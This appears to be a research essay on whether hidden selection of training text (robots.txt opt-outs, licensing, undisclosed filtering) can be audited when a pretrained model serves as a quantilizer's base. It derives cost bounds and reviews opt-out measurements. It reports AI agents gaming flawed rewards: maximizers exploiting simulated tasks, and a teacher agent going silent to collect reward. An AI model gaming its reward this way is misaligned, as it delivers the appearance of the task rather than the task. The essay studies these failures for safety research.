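# Crawl opt-outs, licensing deals and undisclosed filtering: can the hidden selection in a pretrained model be audited when the model serves as a quantilizer's base?

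## Quantilizers, pretrained models and the three ways their training text is selected

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of a stock of ordinary actions, rather than searching for the single best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, described the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer is only as safe as the stock of actions it draws on, and one suggested source for that stock is a language model trained on text that people wrote. Such a model is trained on only part of all human text. Websites refuse crawlers, publishers sell access to their archives, and developers filter what they collect, often without publishing how. Anyone building a quantilizer on such a model needs to ask how this selection affected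 it, but the developer holds most of the evidence.

### Why sample instead of maximizing

Researchers often model an AI agent as an expected-utility maximizer, which scores each outcome with a utility function and takes the action with the highest expected score. But people cannot write a utility function that includes everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash, so it crashes the market if that is the most profitable plan.

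Taylor explains in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) why the failures cluster at the extremes. A paperclip factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an enormous number is probably bad for them. Suppose the utility function is an estimate of true value that is accurate on average over some base distribution (a list of possible actions with a probability for each). The estimate can still be very wrong about rare actions. If an action has a base probability of one in a thousand, its score can be 1,000 points too high and add only one point to the average error. A maximizer picks the action with the highest score, so it tends to pick one whose score is far too high.

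A quantilizer caps the probability of such an action. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by expected utility and selects them from the top until they hold a fraction q of the base's probability. It then samples from the selected actions in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action would push the total past q, only enough of its probability to reach q counts. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

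Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses among ten trading plans, ranked by expected profit. Plan 1 makes the most money and crashes the market; the others are harmless. The table shows what the quantilizer does with two different bases.

| Plan | Even base | Quantilizer on the even base | Cautious base | Quantilizer on the cautious base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (crashes the market) | 10% | 50% | 2% | 10% |
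| 2 | 10% | 50% | 18% | 90% |
| 3 to 10 | 10% each | 0% | 10% each | 0% |

A maximizer would choose plan 1 every time. The quantilizer chooses it half the time on the even base and one time in ten on the cautious base. In both cases the crash is 1/q, or five, times as likely as under the base. The quantilizer's expected cost, meaning the unknown harm that the utility function leaves out, is likewise at most five times the base's. The rest of the protection comes from plan 1 being rare in the base. An operator who mistakes the even base for the cautious one runs five times the risk they think they run, and couldn't detect the mistake from q or the utility function.

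*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the scheme to picking at random from a large heap of apples. If one apple is rotten, the pick is still very likely safe. It then asks where "trusted" distributions would come from, and how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly all at once. MIRI also concedes that the design depends strongly on how one specifies the base, and that it does badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions usually have very high or very low expected utility. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

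### A model of human text as the base

Nobody can write out the distribution of normal human actions by hand, so Adam Jermyn's essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) takes up a suggestion from Taylor's paper to learn it. The essay proposes training a generative model, one that produces new samples resembling its training data, on text written by humans. The model is then given a prompt saying roughly that a good person wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. Its continuations serve as the base distribution for that task.

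To quantilize, one draws many continuations, ranks them by the utility function and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jermyn uses a version that takes less compute, which draws 1/q samples and returns the best. At q = 0.01, that means a hundred samples for each answer. The same cap applies, because drawing a hundred samples can make any given output at most a hundred times as likely to appear.

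Jermyn was unimpressed with quantilizing, arguing that it adds danger about as fast as it adds power and takes a lot of compute. The model might continue the prompt as someone who only thinks of themselves as good. With a small q, the highest-ranked continuation might come from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant human biologist.

A commenter replied that quantilizers should instead be compared with agents that are not built on generative models at all. Quantilizers are supposed to be safer than those agents when the training distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough to do the task. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to matter little, and thought the more important weakness was that the training distribution might not be safe.

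The commenter seems right about the priority, at least for an operator using another company's model. The operator chooses q, but others determined the training distribution. The operator wants the model to imitate a reference distribution of human behaviour or text that one has reason to trust, but the model imitates the text that reached it in training.

### From web page to model

Text reaches a model in several steps, and each of them can change the proportions.

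Selection begins with crawling, in which a program called a crawler follows links and downloads pages. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a non-profit public archive of web pages. The archive's technical settings also select text slightly, because it cuts off files above a size limit. That limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since, according to a correction attached to *Balancing Discovery and Privacy* (Xue, 2024), a post on Common Crawl's blog.

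Next, extraction software strips out menus, advertisements and page code and keeps what looks like the main text. A crude extractor may also lose tables, formulas or the comments under an article. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies, so a press release that a thousand sites reprinted may count once. Whether this brings the text closer to the reference distribution depends on whether the goal was to imitate what people write or what they read.

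Filtering discards much of what is left. Simple rules drop pages that are in the wrong language or are mostly symbols. Trained classifiers score pages for "quality" or toxicity, and the developer sets the cut-off. Weighting determines how often the model trains on the remaining text. A developer can repeat an encyclopedia several times and include only a sample of the forum posts. Some developers also use a model to rewrite text before training.

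Finally, during training, the model learns to predict each word or word fragment from the ones before it. The result is a base model, whose output approximates the prepared text and its proportions.

The effects multiply. Suppose forum posts and news articles are equally common in the reference distribution. A filter keeps half of the posts and all of the news, and the developer then shows the news three times. The model sees six times as much news as forum text. A document's selection weight is how often it enters training relative to how often it occurs in the reference distribution. Here, a news article has six times the average weight of a forum post, counting the posts that were removed. Someone who knew about only the filter or only the repetition would get the ratio wrong.

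Text in this pipeline is selected in three ways: opt-outs, licences and curation. Opt-outs are websites' stated refusals to have their content crawled or used for training. They act mainly at the crawl, where they remove all or part of a site. Licences add text, since a publisher can deliver its archive directly, including paywalled material, and the developer may then give it extra weight. Curation is everything the developer does to the text after collecting it, up to and including weighting, and outsiders can see only what the developer publishes about it.

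The channels also interfere with each other. A newspaper can publicly refuse all AI crawlers while privately selling its archive to one developer. Someone who knew only about the refusal would conclude that the newspaper's text is missing from that developer's training data, when it might be over-represented.

### What a site can express in robots.txt

Of the three channels, opt-outs leave the most public traces, and most of those are in robots.txt. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, give the standard for this file, which goes back to a method that Koster defined in 1994. The file sits at the top level of a site and consists of groups. Each group names one or more crawlers and lists the paths they may or may not fetch:

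```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Here OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, should fetch nothing. The asterisk group applies to every crawler without a group of its own, so a new crawler may fetch everything except the drafts. If an "allow" and a "disallow" rule both match a page, the longer, more specific rule applies.

If a site has no robots.txt file, or the file has no group that applies to the crawler, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. But if a server error prevents it from reading the file, it must treat the whole site as off limits, at least for a while. Compliance is voluntary, and Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise sites that need protection to use a real security measure.

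So the file is a request to named crawlers about fetching. It has no place for several other things a site owner might want to express.

Robots.txt does not let a site accept or refuse a crawler according to the purpose of its visit. Xue warned that a site which blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, withholds its pages from people who use the archive to build search indexes as well as from people who train models. Still, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news-industry standards body IPTC, found that 41.3% of the sites it covered block CCBot. A site that blocks only GPTBot leaves its pages open to Common Crawl, and any developer can then take them from the archive without visiting the site. Google also holds that the standard covers crawling and not how content gets used, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes*. Yet Google stretches the format with Google-Extended,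 which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Google-Extended* as a name that a site can put in robots.txt to refuse the use of its pages for training Gemini models without leaving Google Search.

Opt-outs can also miss copies of a work. In a position paper for a workshop on these controls, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears, and other people quote and repost it. A new opt-out rule also does not affect text that was already collected. HKCERT's *Sites scramble to block ChatGPT web crawler after instructions emerge* pointed out that OpenAI's instructions for blocking GPTBot came too late for GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021.

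On 30 October 2026 Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a way for sites to accept or refuse one purpose, AI training, for all companies at once, by writing an ordinary robots.txt group under the special name `__usage_ai-training`. Kelley works at Anthropic, which has announced plans to support the signal, as have Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets such standards, but could become the de facto standard if the four biggest companies adopt it. The task force's own working group is still revising its definitions of the uses a site might refuse, in Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls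 its support a "voluntary effort" and promises it in the coming months.

Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, gives details that matter for reconstructing the selection. An asterisk group never matches the new name, so no robots.txt file from before the proposal expresses this preference either way. The same line will also have different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat it as a Google-Extended refusal, which also stops Gemini from using the site's pages when it answers users; Microsoft gives sites a separate setting for that. A site owner who wants to appear in Gemini's answers therefore has a reason to accept training, regardless of their views on it.

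The signal governs use after fetching, so a training crawler that honours it will still request the page. Under the old rules, a site owner could check the server's logs for visits from a crawler the site had refused. The new signal allows those visits, and the company complies with it internally, alongside the rest of its curation. The signal states the owner's preference more clearly than the old rules did, but it is harder for the owner to see whether the company followed it.

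### What the user can sample from

How much an outsider can learn also depends on their access to the model. Some developers publish a base model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A user can then draw as many samples as their computing resources allow and compute the probability of any given text. Jermyn's proposal assumes this kind of access. The weights do not come with a list of the training documents, so the user has the base distribution without knowing what text produced it.

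A closed service runs the model on the developer's computers and usually offers only a version trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Given a prompt about a good person with a plan, this version produces the sort of answer that the further training rewarded, which may differ a good deal from what people who write such sentences would write next. This weakens the reason for trusting the base, which was its resemblance to human behaviour, though the answers may well be safer. A test of such a service also measures the combined effects of text selection and further training, which the user cannot easily separate.

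### Characterizing, auditing and bounding

Asking whether outsiders can "audit" the hidden selection runs together three tasks that need different evidence.

Characterizing the selection means describing it, for example by estimating that news makes up 6% of a model's training text, compared with 3% of the reference distribution.

Auditing the hidden selection means checking a claim about it. If a developer says its crawler avoids every site that opts out, the owner of such a site can search the server logs for that crawler's visits. A visit to a forbidden page would refute the claim. If the logs show no visits, that would support the claim for that site only, and the site's text could still have reached the training data through Common Crawl or a copy.

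Bounding the selection means limiting how much harm it can add, without knowing the selection in full. Suppose someone could establish that the base makes no output more than three times as likely as the reference distribution does. Then the expected harm from sampling the base is at most three times that of the reference, and a quantilizer with q = 0.2 can raise it to at most fifteen times that of the reference, whichever documents the developer kept or threw away. This is the most useful of the three for a quantilizer's operator because it directly limits the risk. The bound must also hold for every possible output, including rare ones that a sample is unlikely to contain.

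## What a hidden change in the base does to a quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, however the developer changed the training text. But an operator who judged the base by the reference distribution no longer knows how much harm the guarantee permits. The extra harm depends on how far the base departs from the reference, and can be calculated with a little algebra.

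### Where the factor 1/q comes from

Write B(a) for the probability that the base gives to an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to it. The selected actions hold a fraction q of the base's probability, so scaling them up to sum to one means dividing by q, and a selected action has Q(a) = B(a)/q. The last action to make the cut may get less, and every other action gets zero. In all three cases:

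Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the bound:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base)/q

The proof uses no other fact about the cost, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. The bound is also tight, because if all of the base's expected cost falls on actions that the quantilizer selects, the quantilizer's expected cost is exactly 1/q times the base's.

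The converse also holds. If an agent gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, a cost function that is zero except at that action breaks the bound. So an agent that satisfies the bound for every possible cost function must keep every action within this cap. It gets the most utility under the cap by giving the best actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does. MIRI calls quantilization optimal in this sense.

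### Carey's floor on performance

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turned the cost bound into a floor on how well the agent performs. Carey splits an action's true value into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. People then demonstrate the task. Their demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. The thought is that a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but should at least avoid making it often. If the implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

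E[U] − k/q

where E[U] is the quantilizer's expected explicit reward. Say k is 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that earns 50 has a floor of 40. Lowering q to 0.01 might raise its earnings to 60, but the floor falls to −40.

The floor assumes that the implicit reward is never positive. If actions can have hidden benefits of up to b, the floor drops by a further b(1 − q)/q, because small hidden benefits in most demonstrations can offset severe hidden harms in a few when averaged. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, Carey proves that only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any floor. A model trained on selected text imitates something other than the reference, so in this case it has no guarantee relative to the reference, even at q = 1, where the quantilizer adds no optimization.

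The floor also disappears if the agent can take an action that never occurs in the demonstrations, because the demonstrations put no limit on that action's implicit reward. The reward could be minus a million and the demonstrations would still be k-adequate. If hidden harm has a known limit, either plain maximizing or plain imitation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed explicit rewards. The first rewarded a car for being far to the right, though the intended goal was to reach a finish line. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations, respectively. Agents trained to maximize the explicit reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed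 them.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. Pinball was one of those two, although it was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points to two possible sources of error. The quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, and they only approximated the distribution they were supposed to follow. A quantilizer built on a language model also has both problems.

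### How much a changed base adds

Write R(a) for the probability that the reference distribution gives to an action. Suppose the base never gives any action more than L times that probability, so B(a) ≤ L·R(a). Putting this into the cap gives Q(a) ≤ (L/q)·R(a), and the same multiplying and adding as before gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (L/q) × (expected cost of the reference)

In Carey's version, if the implicit reward is never positive, a hidden loss of k in the reference can grow to Lk in the base, where L is the ratio bound. The floor then becomes E[U] − Lk/q. With L = 3 and k = 1, the quantilizer that scored 50 at q = 0.1 has a floor of 20 instead of the 40 its operator expected.

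L follows from the selection weights if one assumes, for the moment, that the model reproduces its training text exactly. A document's probability in training is its probability in the reference, times its weight w, divided by the average weight. The largest increase for any document is therefore

L = (largest w)/(mean w)

where the mean is over the reference distribution. In the earlier example of tripled news and halved forum posts, the weights are 3 for news and 0.5 on average for forum posts, so the mean is 1.75 and L is about 1.7. L is far below the sixfold gap between the two weights because news went only from half of the reference to six-sevenths of the training text. It couldn't have more than doubled.

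If a share r of the reference is removed and the rest keeps its proportions, the largest weight is 1 and the mean weight is 1 − r, so L = 1/(1 − r). A filter with retention rate α removes a share 1 − α, so L = 1/α. The table uses invented numbers and q = 0.1.

| What happened to the text | L | Largest possible increase in cost over the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 10 times |
| 20% disappeared | 1.25 | 12.5 times |
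| News tripled, half of forum posts cut | 1.7 | 17 times |
| 1% of the text appears five times | 4.8 | 48 times |
| A filter kept 10% | 10 | 100 times |
| The developer added text with no counterpart in the reference | infinite | no limit |

The filter in the fifth row works like an earlier round of quantilization. It ranks documents by a score and keeps the top tenth, and the quantilizer then keeps the top tenth of those by utility. The two factors multiply to 1/(αq), which is 100 here. If the filter's score and the operator's utility function rank everything the same way, the result is exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the reference, which is ten times more aggressive than the q = 0.1 the operator set. If the two rankings differ, 100 is still an upper bound, though the real increase may be far smaller.

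The last row is the worst, because no finite L exists if the base can produce something that the reference never does. Such text can come from machine-written spam pages, or from developers who use a model to rewrite existing documents in new forms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training text, includes instructions for turning scientific documents into lectures and multiple-choice exams. Whether a rewritten lecture has a "counterpart" depends on how finely the operator compares outputs. Almost every long text is unique word for word, so the operator would have to group outputs by what they recommend or do. A lecture that gives the same advice as the original article may then be harmless, while one that includes an error introduced by the model may belong to a group that the reference never contained.

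The operator still has some protection here. If text of the new kind makes up 1% of the base's output, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose it at most 10% of the time. With q = 0.01, it could choose that text every time. The operator would then need a separate argument that the new text isn't very harmful, since the reference contains no evidence about it.

L only limits how much more common an output has become. Removing text altogether affects L by making everything else more common, and a quantilizer can't do harm with an output that its base never produces. But it can lose useful options. If a filter deletes the ten best safe plans, the cost bound doesn't change, but the quantilizer has to choose from a worse list.

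### Why an average difference isn't enough

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies the same ratio to copyright. It compares a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a particular copyrighted work. If no output is more than k times as likely under the first model as under the safe one, then the first model is at most k times as likely as the safe one to reproduce the work. The proof is the same as the one above, with "copies the work" in place of "causes harm".

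Vyas and colleagues also consider a weaker measure, KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions instead of taking the largest ratio. To use it, they need an extra condition, that the logarithm rarely strays far from its average. The difference matters to a quantilizer's operator because the KL divergence can be small even when the largest ratio, L, is large. Suppose a disastrous plan has a probability of one in a million in the reference and one in a thousand in the base, and everything else is practically unchanged. The KL divergence of the base from the reference is only about 0.006 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), but L is 1,000. If the plan has the highest utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it one time in ten, when the operator expected at most one time in ten thousand.

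So a finding that a model's text is close to human text on average is only weak evidence of safety. A quantilizer selects high-ranked outputs, and these may be the rare ones where the two distributions differ.

### One prompt, many steps

Figures for a whole corpus can also be misleading. When a model continues a prompt x, the relevant selection is among the texts that contain x. If a share r_x of those texts disappeared, the factor for that prompt can reach 1/(1 − r_x), whatever happened to the rest of the corpus.

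Suppose opt-outs remove 5% of a corpus, so L for the whole corpus is about 1.05. Suppose also that 1,000 of the original texts contain a particular prompt about tax advice, and 900 of those come from professional publishers who opted out. L for this prompt is therefore 10. If five of the 1,000 texts recommended an illegal scheme and all five remain, their share rises from 0.5% to 5%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then recommend such a scheme up to half the time. Someone using the corpus-wide L would have calculated a limit of about 5%.

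The error can also go the other way. If the developer repeats all news three times and a prompt occurs only in news, the repetition makes no difference to that prompt, because every relevant text has the same weight. But Jermyn's proposal uses prompts about a good person pursuing a particular task, and these may correspond to a small and unusual set of documents. I see no reason to expect that set to have the same removal rate as the whole corpus. If all the relevant texts were removed, the formula gives no value, and the model's reply depends on what it learned from other texts.

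If the model writes one document from start to finish, L still applies however long the document is, because the word-by-word ratios multiply out to the whole document's selection weight divided by the mean. The factor can exceed L when an agent takes several actions and receives new information from the world between them. No one selected the resulting history as a single document, so its ratios no longer cancel in this way. With a factor of up to L at each of T steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to L^T times as likely. At L = 1.1, fifty steps can give a factor of about 117.

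The increase in expected harm also compounds when an agent quantilizes each step separately. In an example of Taylor's, an agent plays two games. In each, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base picks uniformly at random. With q = 12.5%, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always picks two numbers of at least 0.875, which the base would do only one time in 64. If harm occurs only when both numbers are that high, the agent's expected harm is 64 times the base's. An agent that instead ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and samples from the top 12.5% picks pairs that add up to at least 1.5. In most of those pairs, at least one number is below 0.875, so this agent's expected harm is only 8 times the base's.

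For T separate steps on a changed base, the combined factor can therefore reach (L/q)^T. This is very pessimistic. If the decisions are independent and their harms add up, the total harm is at most L/q times the reference's total for any number of decisions. Most everyday tasks are probably closer to this case, but Taylor gives an example where harms don't add. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base does either with equal probability. Another computer happens to save each choice as a 0 or a 1 and eventually runs the file as a program. No single choice is more than twice as likely as under the base, but a million of them could form the code for a dangerous AI.

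Copyright researchers found the same problem. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the limit of Vyas and colleagues on every prompt and still let a user extract a training text word for word, a few bits per prompt over many prompts. Applying a single-prompt limit to a long interaction therefore requires a further argument.

### A model is not its training text

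The formula for L assumed that the model copies the proportions of its training text. Real models generalize, so they give some probability to outputs that no document contained. Even if a filter deletes every description of a harmful plan, the model may still put one together from what it learned elsewhere. Documents on one subject can also change how the model writes about another. The guarantee requires a limit on the outputs, and the selection weights, which describe the documents, don't automatically provide one.

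Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied this gap for a method closely related to quantilization. They consider an agent that maximizes a reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of a base policy. Ideally the base would be a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people, but in practice it's a model that learned to predict that policy. They first show that the agent and the trusted policy can both be very close to the model while the agent is infinitely far from the trusted policy.

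This is because training penalizes a predictor mainly for giving too little probability to things people do, and hardly at all for giving a small probability to things they never do. A model that gives probability 0.001 to an action people never take loses only about 0.001 nats per prediction. But L is then infinite, and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may choose that action every time.

The main theorem is about an ideal predictor that combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour so far, giving shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is a second program that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts near-perfect reward maximization. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it starts with at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. Because the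 two make identical predictions before the event, no amount of data from before it will reduce that fraction. An agent can wait for the event and then act as the second program predicts, which increases its KL divergence from the ideal predictor by a fixed amount.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. Hidden selection might make the problem worse, because if a developer removes nearly everything on some subject, the model will not have seen what people do in many situations involving that subject.

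They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. An agent played a teacher in a chat, Mixtral played the student, and the agent received more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The agent had to stay within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral's own behaviour over the whole chat. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent half of the maximum reward. The agent used much of its 20 nats in the first few replies, after which staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the unmodified model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in about 89% of comparisons.

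These allowances are loose for a quantilizer, whose KL divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain such repeated silence, so they attribute the model's silence to its tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour. They may be right, but they did not check the training text. Web pages contain broken transcripts and templates with blank lines after each speaker's name, and a crude extractor could have let many of them into the training data. Mixtral's developer hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the silence came from training documents and how much from generalization.

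As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If one of the hypotheses is true, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so L is at most 1. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model.

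*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that does run on existing models. It draws an output from one of several models and is less likely to accept it if some of the other models assign it a much lower probability. If it accepts nothing within a set number of rounds, it gives no answer. With a limit of ten rounds, the risk is at most ten times the average risk of the safest models in the group, and the operator doesn't have to know which ones those are. Kalai and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for one prompt at a time and that even harmless models may agree too rarely for the method to answer. The method also needs some of the models to be safe, and models trained on the same filtered crawl could all have the same gap.

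### When selection makes the base safer

L measures how bad a change to the base could be, but it doesn't show whether the change made the base safer or more dangerous. Developers often filter text to remove harmful material, and a filter that does this well makes the base safer than the reference.

Suppose the reference contains 1,000 equally likely plans. Twenty of them do 100 units of harm each and the rest are harmless, so the expected harm is 2. One filter deletes 500 plans, including all 20 harmful ones. Another deletes 500 harmless plans. Both have L = 2, but the base's expected harm is 0 after the first filter and 4 after the second. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then has an expected harm of 0 on the first base and up to 40 on the second.

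The general formula for a base that copies its selected text is

cost of the base = (cost of the reference) × (1 + cov(w, c)/(mean w × mean c))

where cov(w, c) is the covariance between selection weight and cost. It's positive if harmful text tends to have more weight than average, and negative if it tends to have less. If the two are unrelated, the selection leaves the base's expected cost where it was, even if the developer threw away nine-tenths of the text. For an operator, learning the sign of the covariance could be worth more than learning the exact retention rate. But the sign can differ between kinds of harm: a filter that removes violent stories might also remove reports of industrial accidents, and so make careless engineering advice more common.

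There is evidence that removing text on a dangerous subject can make a model safer. *Deep Ignorance* reports in its title that filtering the training text builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it, cites this work as showing that strict filtering can leave models deeply ignorant of particular technical topics. This kind of filtering suits a quantilizer well if the dangerous plans require knowledge that the model can't reconstruct.

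In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, adding synthetic documents that describe AI systems behaving well improved alignment more than only filtering out discussion of AI systems behaving badly. Those synthetic documents have no counterpart in a reference made up of human text, so an exact comparison makes L infinite, even though the models behaved better. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that the model trained only on filtered text had seen little about how an AI should act when the stakes are high, and so had probably not learned the considerations involved. Deleting a document that describes harm also removes whatever it teaches about avoiding harm. For example, an article about a fraud may contain instructions for committing it, but also most of what the model would have learned about why people shouldn't.

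## What measurements of websites show about opt-outs

Any visitor can read a site's robots.txt file, and web archives keep old copies, so researchers can reconstruct which sites refused which crawlers, and when. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first long record of this kind. It covers 14,000 of the web domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training corpora made from Common Crawl. For each domain, it uses monthly copies of the robots.txt file and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, taken from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

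### Restrictions on three public corpora

The domains come from two samples. The head sample contains the 2,000 domains with the most text in each of three corpora, about 3,950 in total after removing duplicates. The random sample consists of 10,000 of the ten million domains that appear in all three corpora. News sites, encyclopedias and forums make up 72.9% of the head sample, while personal and organizational sites, blogs and shops dominate the random sample.

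Longpre and colleagues count text in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. They call a token restricted if its domain fully blocks a crawler from at least one of seven organizations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. This definition includes text from a site that blocks only Cohere, but excludes text from a newspaper that blocks crawlers from its archive and leaves its front page open.

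The table shows their results. The last column is L, calculated from the earlier formula L = 1/(1 − r) with the original corpus as the reference, assuming that a new crawl skipped all the restricted text.

| Text | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 | L for a crawl that skipped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of the three corpora | about 1% | 5–7% | 1.05–1.08 |
| Largest domains | under 3% | 20–33% | 1.25–1.5 |
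| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | nearly 45% | about 1.8, within news |

Most of the increase in opt-outs came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended in 2023. The increase looks harmless for the corpora as a whole, because a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could multiply the reference's expected cost by at most 10.8 instead of 10. The danger is in prompts whose relevant texts come mainly from sites that opt out.

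Longpre and colleagues also have some evidence about which prompts those might be. They compared C4's largest domains with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. News supplied nearly 40% of the text on those domains, but fewer than 1% of the conversations concerned news. More than 30% of the conversations asked for stories, role-play or poetry, which those domains rarely contain. The WildChat users reached ChatGPT through a technical website, so they may not be typical. If an operator's prompts resemble theirs, the heaviest refusals cover text with no obvious connection to the prompts. The refusals may still do harm, because a model probably learns a good deal from news articles about what happens after people carry out a plan.

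Terms of service restrict far more text. By April 2024, 45–55% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose terms prohibited crawling or AI use. These estimates are rough, and the one for RefinedWeb has a margin of 30 percentage points either way. A developer who skipped all this text would have an L of about 2, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore terms of service.

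A site's terms of service and its robots.txt file often conflict. Some sites forbid crawling in their terms but have no robots.txt file (35.1%), and others have a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms (20.3%), though Longpre and colleagues don't make clear what total these percentages refer to. Some sites allow non-commercial use in their terms but block academic crawlers as well as commercial ones. An auditor checking whether a developer respected a site owner's wishes must first decide which document expresses them.

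### A different web for each developer

The totals above include text from any site that refuses at least one crawler. In April 2024, the share of text on C4's largest domains that was closed to a given organization's crawlers varied widely by organization.

| Organization | Text its crawler may not fetch | L for its own crawl of these domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 1.35 |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 1.15 |
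| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 1.15 |
| Google (AI use) | 9.8% | 1.11 |
| Cohere | 4.9% | 1.05 |
| Meta | 4.1% | 1.04 |

Each developer that obeys robots.txt can therefore crawl a different part of the web. An article on a site that blocks only GPTBot has a selection weight of zero in OpenAI's own crawl and a normal weight in Meta's. An outsider can't work out what "the opted-out web" contains and then apply the answer to every model, because it depends on the developer and the date of the crawl.

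Much of the variation looks accidental. Among sites that refused at least one of the organizations, 91.5% refused OpenAI and only 52.2% refused Meta. Longpre and colleagues think site owners probably didn't know about the smaller AI crawlers or couldn't keep their lists up to date. Some owners also got the names wrong. On 4.5% of sites, the robots.txt file disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic did not recognize as its own names, but did not disallow ClaudeBot, Anthropic's documented crawler. ClaudeBot could therefore comply with robots.txt and still fetch everything on those sites, although their owners had evidently tried to refuse it.

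Websites bar OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text and Common Crawl's from 13.3%, so at least 12.6% is closed to OpenAI's crawlers but open to Common Crawl's. OpenAI could obey every rule addressed to it and still use Common Crawl's archive to get nearly half of the text that its own crawlers are barred from.

In newer figures, the gap between the well-known developers appears to have narrowed, at least among news publishers. In the IPTC survey of about 500 publishers, 38.1% refuse GPTBot, 37.5% ClaudeBot, 30.5% Meta's crawler and 29.9% Google-Extended. The comparison with 2024 is loose because IPTC counts sites and Longpre and colleagues count tokens. Fewer publishers still refuse the less familiar crawlers, with 13.4% refusing DeepSeek's and 6.3% refusing one named Grok. About half (50.9%) refuse none of the 63 AI crawlers that IPTC tracks, while about a quarter refuse more than 20.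 IPTC's count includes publishers that refused its own crawler, because excluding them would drop the sites most likely to refuse AI crawlers.

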